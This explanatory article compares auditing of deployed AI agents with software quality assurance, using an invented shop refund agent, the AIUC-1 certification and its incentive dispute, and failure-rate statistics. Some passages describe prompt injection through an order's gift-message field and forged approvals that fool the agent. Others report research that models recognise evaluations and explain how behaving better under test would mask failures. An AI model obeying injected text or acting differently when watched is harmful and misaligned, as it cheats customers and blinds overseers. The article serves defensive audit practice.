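# Auditing and Monitoring Deployed AI Agents, Compared with Software Quality Assurance

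## What is an audit of an AI agent, and what does software quality assurance do?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human direction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly describes agents as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect real systems, in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Organisations now let agents change customer records, spend money, write code and send messages, and they need a way to tell whether the agents do this properly.

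An audit of an AI agent is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. The evidence can include test results, records of past actions, lists of permissions and the approvals behind each change. The criteria may come from a contract, a company policy or a law. Software quality assurance (QA), which is much older than agent auditing, consists of the planned activities that give an organisation confidence that its software and the process that produces it meet requirements. Many organisations that deploy agents already have QA staff and procedures, so the practical question for them is how much of this they can reuse for auditing agents.

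*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the phrase "auditing agentic AI" has two meanings. It can mean that independent reviewers examine an organisation's agents, or that an audit department uses its own agents to check the organisation's controls. An audit of an agent is the first kind, whatever tools the auditor uses.

### One request, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop uses a "refund agent" for customer service. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds of up to 200 euros and send emails. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

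The message goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its requests. The harness combines the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of the available tools into one long text. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, a single request to act through other software. Here, it is a short structured request to look up the order. The model cannot open the order database itself, so the harness runs the query and adds the result (one kettle, 64 euros, delivered on Tuesday) to the text. The model then reads the whole text again.

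The model then makes a tool call to request a refund of 64 euros. The harness compares the amount with the limit, passes the request to the payment system and returns the confirmation. The model makes another tool call to email the customer, and the run ends. Nobody at the shop specified this order of steps. If the record had shown that the kettle was bought three years ago, the model might have declined the refund or written back to ask for a photograph.

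The trace is the ordered record of the run's inputs, tool calls, results, outputs and, where the organization keeps it, the model's written reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, and "scaffold" as another word for harness. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, prefer "trajectory" and argue that many failures are visible only in the trajectory because the final answer looks fine.

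A trace can still give a false picture of what an agent accomplished. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the surrounding systems when the run ends. A booking agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. For the refund agent, an auditor can find out whether the money moved by checking the payment system's own records.

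Responsibility for the refund agent may be spread over several companies. A developer builds a model or an agent, and a deployer puts it to use. The shop is the deployer, and it may have bought the model from one firm and the harness from another. Anthropic stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together, so a model that scored well in another harness may not perform as well in the shop's.

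### Testing, evaluation, monitoring and audit

People use these four words loosely, often for one another. They answer different questions.

| Activity | Question | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Does this part do what its specification requires? | The engineers who build the agent |
| Evaluation | How well, and how often, does the whole agent handle tasks of a given kind? | The developer, the deployer or an outside evaluation group |
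| Monitoring | What is the agent doing in real use, and does anything look wrong? | The deployer's operations staff and their software, sometimes the developer |
| Audit | Does the evidence show that the agent, and the people running it, met the criteria? | Someone outside the team that built or runs the agent |

The refund agent's 200-euro limit shows how an audit differs from software quality assurance. In quality assurance, an engineer tests the limit by sending the harness a request for 250 euros and checking that the harness refuses. The engineer knows the right answer in advance, and the test either passes or fails.

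An evaluation runs the whole agent through simulated conversations and grades what it does. Some of the simulated customers plead or falsely claim a manager's permission. Anthropic outlines a similar refund evaluation, in which ordinary code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund stayed within a set amount and that the records show it as processed. A second AI model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

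Monitoring begins once the agent is in use. Suppose it shows that a customer was refunded 150 euros on Monday and another 150 on Tuesday for the same order. Each refund was within the limit, so the engineer's test passed correctly. An auditor would want to know whether the shop's written policy limits each refund or the total refunded per order, who set the limit in the harness, whether anyone approved it, and how many other orders show the same pattern. The auditor would then report the answers and a finding.

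The literature uses these terms less consistently than the table does. Anthropic defines an evaluation as a test made up of an input and logic for grading the output. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system that is in at least partial operation, including evaluation. For agents, it is more useful to define monitoring narrowly, as continuing observation of an agent in use, by people or software, to detect problems.

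"Audit" is the most contested of the four. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) counts evaluations of AI systems as one of five kinds of audit, alongside audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. Under that scheme, a deployment audit would assess the risks of giving a system a particular power, such as internet access or, in the shop's case, the refund tool.

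Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit more strictly. A third party must rigorously verify what leading AI developers claim about safety and security, and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards, using access to non-public information. They argue that evaluating a model in isolation cannot support an audit's conclusion, because risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and governance. They are writing about the companies that build the most capable models, but the reasoning also applies reasonably well to a shop with a refund agent, where an excellent evaluation score doesn't show whether staff ever read the alerts. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software and users' habits change. They want findings to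 state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions fail.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact account of auditing for deployed agents, and it distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is to be able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who is responsible for any violation. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and a system has it if it keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. The auditor also has to establish the context in which the agent acted and whether the evidence can be trusted.

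Their scheme allows three verdicts: the agent complied with the policy, it violated the policy, or the case is undecidable from the record. If the shop requires an identity check before every refund and the trace has no field for identity checks, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. Nian and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that audits are still needed when bad actions are blocked as they happen, because a blocked action needs an explanation and an action that went through needs a trace. They have not carried out a complete audit of this kind on a single deployed system, so the scheme is for now a specification of what an audit needs, with evidence for some of its parts.

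### What software quality assurance covers

Standards for software QA go back to 1979, when the engineering body IEEE issued the first version of its standard 730. In a talk on the revised version, Heimann (2014) calls the 1979 version the first software engineering standard ever published. The stated purpose of the revision, IEEE's *Software Quality Assurance Processes* (2014), is to help projects produce and collect evidence that can justify confidence in their software.

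The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference work on software engineering, gives a standard definition of QA as activities that "define and assess the adequacy of software processes" and provide evidence that those processes suit their purpose and yield products of suitable quality. Testing runs a program to look for errors, whereas QA assesses whether the whole development process, including the tests, deserves confidence. Heimann lists testing, reviewing and auditing among the things QA is not. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* says that QA is "not only testing", which fits common usage better because testing is usually treated as one part of QA.

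Suppose the shop had built an ordinary web form that issues refunds by fixed rules, instead of an agent. Work on it would start with requirements, a written statement of what the form must do, such as pay out only for delivered orders and never more than 200 euros. Colleagues would then review the requirements and the design, and later the code, before it joins the main program. They start reviewing early because a fault costs far more to fix once someone has coded it.

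The engineers then test the form with chosen inputs, checking that it accepts 200.00 euros and refuses 200.01. They stop testing and ship the form when the results meet release criteria set beforehand. In defect tracking, staff log and classify each fault that still occurs, follow it until someone resolves it, and look for its root cause so that the same kind of fault does not come back.

Across these steps, engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the product meets the specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose. The form could pass verification by refusing 200.01 euros, as specified, and still fail validation because half the shop's goods cost more than that. For very critical software, a separate organisation may do both jobs, which is called independent verification and validation. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* requires that organisation to be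 technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Software engineers were also using audits well before AI agents existed. The guide treats audits as more formal than reviews and notes that rules often require third parties to perform them.

Change management is how an organisation records, assesses, approves, releases and, if needed, reverses changes to its systems. For the web form, raising the limit to 300 euros requires a request, an approval and a note of which version went live, so that staff can restore the old one.

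### From release checks to continuous operation

Most of the steps above come before release, where teams long focused their effort. Rao and colleagues describe how this changed. Software teams began "shifting left", or moving quality checks earlier in development, largely by automating tests. By 2008 the field was coming together around DevOps, which combines development and operations in one cycle so that a team builds, tests, releases and monitors its software continuously. MLOps later brought automated monitoring to machine-learning systems, whose accuracy can fall when real-world conditions no longer match their training data. More recently, firms have proposed "LLMOps" for large language models and "AgentOps" for agents. Rao and colleagues judge that the tools inherited from DevOps and MLOps cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

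Checking therefore spread earlier into development and later into daily use. The case for later checks is especially strong with AI. Rao and colleagues observe that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, while real users bring variations that no test author planned. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

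Automated evaluations and monitoring cannot replace each other. According to Anthropic, automated evaluations are repeatable and do not harm customers, but they create false confidence when they do not match real usage. Monitoring covers real usage, but it reveals problems only after they have reached users, and live traffic does not come with correct answers to compare against.

The practice of monitoring deployed AI is still unsettled. In 2025 NIST held three workshops on the subject, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." A team running the web form can start from a fairly settled list of checks, such as whether the form is up, how fast it responds and how many errors it produces. The refund agent could pass all of those checks and still send refunds to the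 wrong people.

### Where agents strain the comparison

An AI agent can make different tool calls each time it gets the same request, so a task that passed yesterday may fail today even though nothing has changed. Huo and colleagues contrast this with traditional software, where the same input gives the same output. The contrast is slightly overstated, since software engineers have long dealt with "flaky" tests that pass and fail at random. But they treat flakiness as a problem to remove, whereas variation is normal in an agent. Evaluators therefore run each task several times, and use statistics to decide how many runs they need.

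The tasks are also open-ended. Testers call the problem of deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct the oracle problem. Huo and colleagues find it especially acute for agents because many different responses may be equally acceptable. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the result as a failure, but Anthropic considered the solution better for the customer. An airline might well consider it a failure too. Runs can also be long, often more than 40 steps when an agent resolves a software issue, and the effects of an early misreading may appear only near the end.

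The refund agent's model receives the shop's rules and the customer's words in one text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow. A complaint about a kettle might contain a line that directs the agent to email another customer's order details. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Ordinary programs have a similar weakness, in which an attacker types code into a form field, but engineers can usually fix it by keeping commands and data strictly separate. Huo and colleagues note that resistance to prompt injection is hard to test because testers have to construct hostile inputs and have no systematic way to do so.

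Agents have real side effects, such as deleting files, issuing payments and crossing permission boundaries, and Nian and colleagues conclude that their failures are no longer only problems of content. A chatbot that gets the returns policy wrong misinforms the customer, but a refund agent that makes the same mistake also pays out the shop's money and the customer receives an email confirming the refund.

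## What does an auditor check before an agent is deployed?

Before a company deploys ordinary software, it usually runs acceptance tests to compare the finished product with what it ordered and decide whether to accept it. A pre-deployment audit of an agent supports the same decision and follows a similar sequence.

| Step in the agent audit | Matching step in acceptance testing |
|---|---|
| Fix the scope | Identify the version and environment under test |
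| State the task and the forbidden outcomes | Agree on acceptance criteria |
| Rank the risks | Choose which functions to test hardest |
| Inspect documents and configuration | Review the documentation and the delivered settings |
| Test the controls | Test functions, including with invalid inputs |
| Test the agent with ordinary and hostile inputs | Run user scenarios and penetration tests |
| Record findings | Log defects |
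| Retest the fixes | Repeat failed tests and check for regressions |
| State a conclusion and its limits | Sign off, with a list of known defects |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, has published a detailed list of the evidence such an audit needs. The list is in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC wrote the list with banks in mind, but an online shop can use most of it.

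### Scope, task and risks

The auditor starts by writing down which system the audit covers. For the hypothetical refund agent, the auditor would list the model and its version, the harness release, the text of the shop's standing instructions, the three tools, the customer data each tool can reach, and the customers the agent will serve. AIUC would add any memory the agent keeps between conversations, any other agents it can call, and the points where a person must approve an action.

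Some model developers offer a general model name that always points to their newest release. If the shop's harness uses such a name, the agent may be running a different model a week after the audit, so the auditor would ask the shop to specify a fixed version.

Next, the auditor needs a statement of what the agent may do and what it must never do. AIUC calls this the operating envelope and includes the agent's goals, users, data, tools, limits and rules for passing a case to a person. The refund agent may refund a delivered order to the original payment method, but it must not pay into a different account or reveal one customer's details to another. The auditor can also ask the shop whether its limit applies to each refund or to the whole order, which would settle the question raised by the two 150-euro refunds. Some of the shop's instructions may be too vague to audit. For example, the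 auditor can't test "Be generous with loyal customers" until the shop says who counts as loyal and how much the agent may give them.

Ranking the risks helps the auditor decide where to spend time. AIUC suggests looking at the size and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and at how long staff would need to detect and reverse a mistake. The auditor can use these to estimate the worst-case loss. Suppose the harness lets the refund agent pay out 200 euros at a time, up to 30 times an hour, and nobody looks at the alerts between 17:00 and 9:00. An attacker who found a reliable trick at closing time could take 200 × 30 × 16 = 96,000 euros by morning. A cap of 5,000 euros in any 24 hours would limit the loss to 5,000 euros, and the shop can add this cap before anyone has tested the model.

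Some harms can't be measured in euros. The shop can often recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot recall an email that gives a customer's home address to a stranger. An auditor would therefore probably rank the email as a greater risk than the refund, even if the email seemed much less likely.

### Documents, configuration and controls

The auditor then reads the shop's documents and compares them with the live system's settings. These include the refund policy, the list of risks, earlier test results, the contract with the model's developer and the record of who approved the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) contain procedures for auditing organisations that, like the shop, use AI services.

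Any mismatch between the agent's documentation and its live settings counts as a finding on its own. For example, the policy might give a limit of 200 euros while the live harness allows 500, because an engineer raised the limit for a demonstration and forgot to lower it. The auditor also lists the agent's permissions and checks whether the task needs each one.

How the auditor tests a control depends on where the control sits. If the 200-euro limit is part of the harness's code, the auditor can test it by sending requests directly to the harness, including less obvious ones such as a refund of minus 50 euros, a refund for somebody else's order, and two refunds for the same order within a second. The harness should respond the same way every time, so this part of the audit is ordinary software testing. If the limit is only in the model's instructions, the model will probably follow it most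 of the time, and the auditor can only estimate how often. Moving a rule from the instructions into the code is one of the most useful changes an audit can lead to.

AIUC gives a similar example, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The company being audited shows the auditor its list of approved tools, its transaction limits and its records of tool calls. If it has chosen to require human approval for sensitive actions, it also shows evidence of this. An independent tester then tries to make the agent take forbidden actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its task.

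AIUC also wants staff to be able to pause an agent, and someone to test that they can. For the refund agent, the auditor could ask the employee on duty to stop it in the middle of a test conversation, and time how long it takes. This could reveal problems that reading the written stopping procedure might not, such as the only person who knows the password being away.

### Ordinary and hostile conversations

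Once the auditor knows which limits the code enforces, they test how the whole agent behaves within them. The ordinary test cases come from the shop's daily work, such as a cracked kettle, a parcel that never arrives, a wrong order number, or a refund request in a mixture of German and English. Some cases should end in a refusal, because an agent that refunds everyone would pass any test made up only of valid claims.

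In the hostile cases, the tester tries to produce the outcomes on the forbidden list. A simulated customer might forward a forged email in which a manager approves a late refund. Hostile text can also reach the model through a tool, so a tester who only types into the chat window would miss some attacks. If the shop lets buyers add a gift message to an order, an attacker can write instructions in that field, and the model will read them when it looks up the order.

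The auditor judges each run by the payment and email records as well as by the agent's replies. The shop and the auditor should agree on the pass criteria in advance, such as never disclosing another customer's data and wrongly refusing at most one in a hundred valid claims. The auditor can then use statistics to work out how many runs are needed to support such a figure.

Suppose the agent pays out in 3 of 40 conversations that contain the forged approval. The auditor records the rule the agent broke, the traces of the three runs, the amounts paid, the severity of the failure, and who must fix it by when. Acceptance testers log defects in much the same form, but they usually expect to reproduce a defect on demand. The agent did not pay out in the other 37 conversations, so an engineer who tries the forged email once or twice may conclude that nothing is wrong.

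The shop could add an instruction telling the model to ignore forwarded approvals. The agent might then pass the same 40 conversations but still accept a forged chat message or letter, so the retest needs new wordings as well as the old ones. A more reliable fix is for the harness to check the delivery date itself and refuse late refunds regardless of what the model has read. That fix can cause a regression. A customer whose kettle fails after eleven months may have a valid guarantee claim, which the new check would reject, so the retest also has to repeat the ordinary cases.

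### The auditor's conclusion

AIUC wants the written conclusion to identify the system and the limits it operates within, the evidence, the main findings and limitations, the remaining risks, the conditions of approval, the person accountable for the decision and the changes that would require a new assessment. For the refund agent, the auditor might conclude that the tested version met the criteria for conversations in English and German, with a limit of 200 euros per order and a daily cap. The auditor would also state that nobody tested it in French, that two low-severity findings remain open, and that a new model version or a fourth tool would require a new assessment.

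Limits like these are easily lost when someone condenses a long report into one line of a sales presentation. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that readers may learn very little from even technically rigorous evaluations if the people reporting them are selective or unclear. For example, a reader told that an agent passed 98% of its tests also needs to know what the tests were and whether the failures were clumsy emails or payments to fraudsters.

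AIUC leaves the decision about releasing the agent to the institution that will use it, not to the auditor. The institution also remains accountable for the result. The shop might accept the open findings, restrict the agent to refunds of up to 50 euros, or decide not to deploy it.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

A vendor that sells agents to hundreds of companies would rather not be audited separately for each customer. In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a private standard under which a vendor can have an agent certified once and show the certificate to every buyer. The published text of the 15 July 2026 release contains 51 active requirements in six domains.

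| Domain | Active requirements | An example that bears on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection and other attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Define the risks and grade their severity |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent tool calls that go beyond the agent's authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person responsible for approving each kind of change |
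| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor should have and others that it may have. For tool calls, a vendor should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each call before carrying it out, cap transactions and log every call. Human approval of sensitive calls is optional. Some whole requirements are optional too, including flagging risky outputs for human review and letting users intervene in real time. A buyer should know that a refund agent could therefore earn the certificate without any person approving a refund, though that may be sensible for refunds as small as 64 euros for a kettle.

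Under the standard, outside experts must also test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls. Attacks on the system must be tested at least quarterly too. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, in the compliance catalogue myctrl.tools, marks the tool-call tests as mandatory. The requirement specifies who should run these tests, how often, and what records to keep, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable failure rate, so the tester has to choose one.

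Auditors accredited by AIUC examine the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, describes the process. After the parties agree on the scope, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and help the vendor close them. AIUC then tests the agent with attacks and other difficult scenarios, and Schellman or another auditor assesses the evidence. The whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

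Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the certificate lasts 12 months and the vendor must pass quarterly technical tests to keep it. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, found no published procedure for handling a failed test. A buyer whose contract depends on the certificate would want to know whether the vendor would lose it immediately or have time to repair the agent, and how much time.

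UiPath (2026), which makes software that automates office work, announced in March 2026 that three of its products had been certified: Agents, Autopilot and IXP, which processes documents. Schellman was the auditor, and outside evaluators tested the products in more than 2,000 scenarios. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* lists the failures they looked for, including agents exceeding their authority, leaks of sensitive data, prompt injection and costly invented facts.

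The scenario library grew from more than 1,000 scenarios in November 2025, according to UiPath, to more than 5,000 by mid-2026, according to Mindgard. Mindgard cautions that many of these are variants of one attack, such as the same injected instruction in another language, and that how well the scenarios fit the agent's tools and permissions matters more than how many there are. The total also doesn't show how many scenarios an agent failed, or how badly.

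The UiPath certificate is good evidence that outsiders attacked those products and examined the company's controls. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when a customer connects a UiPath agent to its own payment system and writes its own instructions. AIUC likewise told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates can inform a buyer's checks but do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly set up.

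### The dispute about AIUC's incentives

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has followed compliance certificates for many years, considers the AIUC-1 certificate useful evidence but has doubts about some of the arrangements behind it (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what qualifies, which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an agent that only looks up orders and then sell a version that also pays refunds. AIUC offered the Financial Stability Board a definition of an agent in July 2026, but a definition would not stop a vendor from submitting its safest product. Schellman reports that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, which is reassuring, but it does not describe this as a requirement. This is the easiest of Zeltser's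 objections for a buyer to deal with, because the buyer can ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered and compare the answer with what is on sale.

The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser thinks that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged SOC 2, a widely used attestation of a service company's general controls. Vendors seeking AIUC-1 certification have a growing choice of auditors. The standards body BSI offers the controls audit, as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. More competition can lower prices and shorten queues, but it can also increase the pressure to please clients. AIUC's own technical tests offer some protection because a vendor can't avoid them by choosing a lenient auditor.

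That protection depends on AIUC, and Zeltser's main objection is to the number of roles AIUC plays. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. According to Schellman's account of the process, AIUC also helps vendors fix weaknesses in their agents and then tests the repaired agents. If AIUC overlooks a weakness during the repairs, it may well overlook it again in the test.

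AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since the company would directly bear losses on certified agents. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents passing the AIUC-1 audit could earn better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do, and that this gives vendors a reason to improve their practices sooner. He called top-down regulation "hard to get right" and said that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary safety commitments.

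The reply has some force, but less than it appears to. Citing media reports, Mindgard describes AIUC as an underwriter working with a licensed insurer, which issues the policies and pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how small the losses are. If this description is right, a year of large claims would reduce AIUC's income, but the insurer would bear most of the loss. Customers also buy insurance separately from certification. Suppose AIUC certifies 100 agents and the owners of 20 buy insurance. A careless certificate for one of the other 80 could hurt AIUC's reputation, but it would not lead to an insurance claim.

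An insurer has a motive to test well because it needs to know how risky an agent is, but it can insure a risky agent profitably if the premium is high enough. Its motive to measure risk accurately is therefore stronger than its motive to refuse a certificate. Buyers see only the certificate, so AIUC would help them by publishing how many applicants fail and how losses from certified agents compare with losses from other agents.

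AIUC disclosed to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create false confidence across many institutions. In October 2026 it partnered with AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) reports that the two now offer a combined assurance based on SOC 2 and AIUC-1. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. AICPA's involvement may answer part of Zeltser's complaint that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority, but the conflict between AIUC's roles would remain unless someone else took over some of them.

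On balance, Zeltser is right about the structure, and nobody in this dispute has shown that the structure has produced a bad certificate. He advises treating the report as evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Why good test results may not predict behaviour in use

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest can pass an agent that later does badly, because a test setting differs from the workplace. The shop's real database may have duplicates and half-finished returns that the test database lacks. Real customers also tend to explain themselves less clearly than simulated ones. They may send a photograph of the wrong kettle, lose patience, and come back two days later with a different story. Attackers also learn from each other, so a trick that nobody knew during the audit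 may have spread through an online forum a month later.

Testing the live system removes some of these differences, and Schellman describes AIUC's technical tests as evaluating performance in production. But the tester still invents the customers and the attacks.

A different problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise tests. It asked them to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from an evaluation or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human comparison group. Both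 the models and the people did better on agents' tasks than on chat conversations, which is a concern for anyone auditing agents. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

This experiment did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and they may not. If they do, the failure rate an auditor measures can be far from the real one. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's conversations, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%. Over 10,000 real conversations a month, the shop would expect 40 violations and get about 200. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 0.4% but would not bring the estimate closer to 2%.

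An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests with the personal details changed, and by avoiding obvious placeholders such as a customer called Jane Doe with no order history. The auditor can also run the same case in a realistic and an obviously artificial version. If the agent behaves better in the artificial one, the auditor has reason to distrust the good results. The shop can then begin with a trial in which the agent handles real requests but an employee decides on every refund. If the employee has to overrule the agent much more often than the audit suggested, the shop finds out before the agent has issued any refunds itself.

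## How many test runs are enough when an agent behaves differently each time?

Suppose a refund agent correctly handles a claim for a cracked kettle on its first test. This is weak evidence that it handles the claim reliably, because an agent that gets it wrong half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing a single test.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar, ten times per task. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. Across repeated runs, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 for similarity, where 1 means identical, and the details the models filled in, such as dates and search words, scored 0.69. The final wording matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Newer models may vary less than the older ones tested, which included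 GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found variation in all four of its models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across 8,000 runs, they averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions for the same input.

### What each run should check

The agent might tell the customer "I've refunded your kettle" or "Your 64 euros are on their way", and both are fine. Requiring one exact wording would fail good runs, but accepting any friendly confirmation would pass a run in which the agent never issued the refund. Yagubyan likens checking an agent's text to checking a program's log messages while ignoring its return values.

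The test should therefore check the outcome in the shop's own records. For the kettle, the payment system should show exactly one refund of 64 euros to the original payment method, and one email should have gone to the right address.

A correct final state can also hide a problem. The agent might open another customer's order while searching for the right one, then pay the correct refund. The payment records would look correct, and only the tool calls would show that it had opened the wrong order. A good test therefore also searches the trace for forbidden actions. Huo and colleagues observe that developers often inspect traces in separate tools while debugging but rarely turn those inspections into automated tests. They cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only 7–8% of tests cover security, performance and similar requirements.

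Only some variation between runs matters. In Yagubyan's experiment, models that called tools in a consistent order completed 90.2% of tasks correctly, compared with 61.2% for less consistent models. Variation in the details did not predict failure, probably because much of it was as trivial as "Alice" and "alice". But some details do matter, such as refunding 46 euros to a customer who paid 64, so the shop's tests should check amounts and account numbers strictly and allow phrasing to vary. A consistent agent can also be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong.

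### How rare can a failure be if nobody has seen one?

The auditor wants to know how often the agent pays a refund it should have refused. Call the chance of this in one run *p*. The chance of a clean run is 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor then finds the failure rate at which such a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

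(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent completes *n* test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which *n* clean runs would have had a 5% chance of happening. Any higher rate would have made them even less likely. For more than a few dozen runs, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

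| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 refunds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 722 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The top row may look like a misprint, but an agent that fails 95% of the time does pass one test in twenty.

If the shop grew to 10,000 refunds a day, an agent that made no mistakes in 2,995 test runs could still make ten mistakes a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. The shop has to decide whether ten a day is tolerable, which depends on whether the mistakes are 15-euro overpayments or payments to fraudsters.

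The same arithmetic applies to the retest of the forged manager's approval, which had fooled the agent in 3 of 40 conversations. If the repair had no effect and the true failure rate was 7.5%, 40 clean runs would occur only about 4% of the time. A clean retest is therefore fair evidence that the repair had some effect. A repair that halved the failure rate would produce 40 clean runs about 22% of the time.

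Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 4,740 runs if one of them fails, compared with 2,995 if none do. The auditor must also fix the length of the series in advance and report all of it, because someone who starts again after each failure will eventually get a series with no failures from almost any agent.

### What if the runs are too alike?

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the test cases resemble real ones. Both assumptions fail easily.

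Suppose the tester writes 30 customer messages and runs each one 100 times, for 3,000 runs in total. Suppose also that the agent always fails on a certain kind of claim, such as an order paid partly with a gift card, and that 1% of real claims are of this kind. There is a 74% chance (0.99^30) that none of the 30 messages includes such a claim. In that case, repeating the messages would not expose the failure, and the tester would probably see 3,000 clean runs and report a failure rate below 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

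The test setup can also make runs alike. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that some model providers store answers to identical requests and return the stored copy, so the hundredth run may just repeat the first. Conditions can also change during the test. Engineers at Anthropic have noticed that agents' pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. They also found that scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, rose by 1.54 percentage points when the agent's computer had five times as much memory. If a tester runs the old version on Monday morning and the new one on Friday night, any difference in their scores may come from the test conditions rather than the agent. Alternating the two versions on the same machines avoids most of this problem.

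Drawing test cases at random from recent real requests is the best way to make them representative, though rare kinds of claim may still be missing. Huo and colleagues report no widely accepted standard for deciding whether a set of agent tests covers enough. A model may also recognise the tests and behave better during them, and the formula can't correct for this.

Fraudsters are a further problem because they don't choose their messages at random. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop should therefore ask what happens when an attacker keeps trying, and whether anything in the harness stops them.

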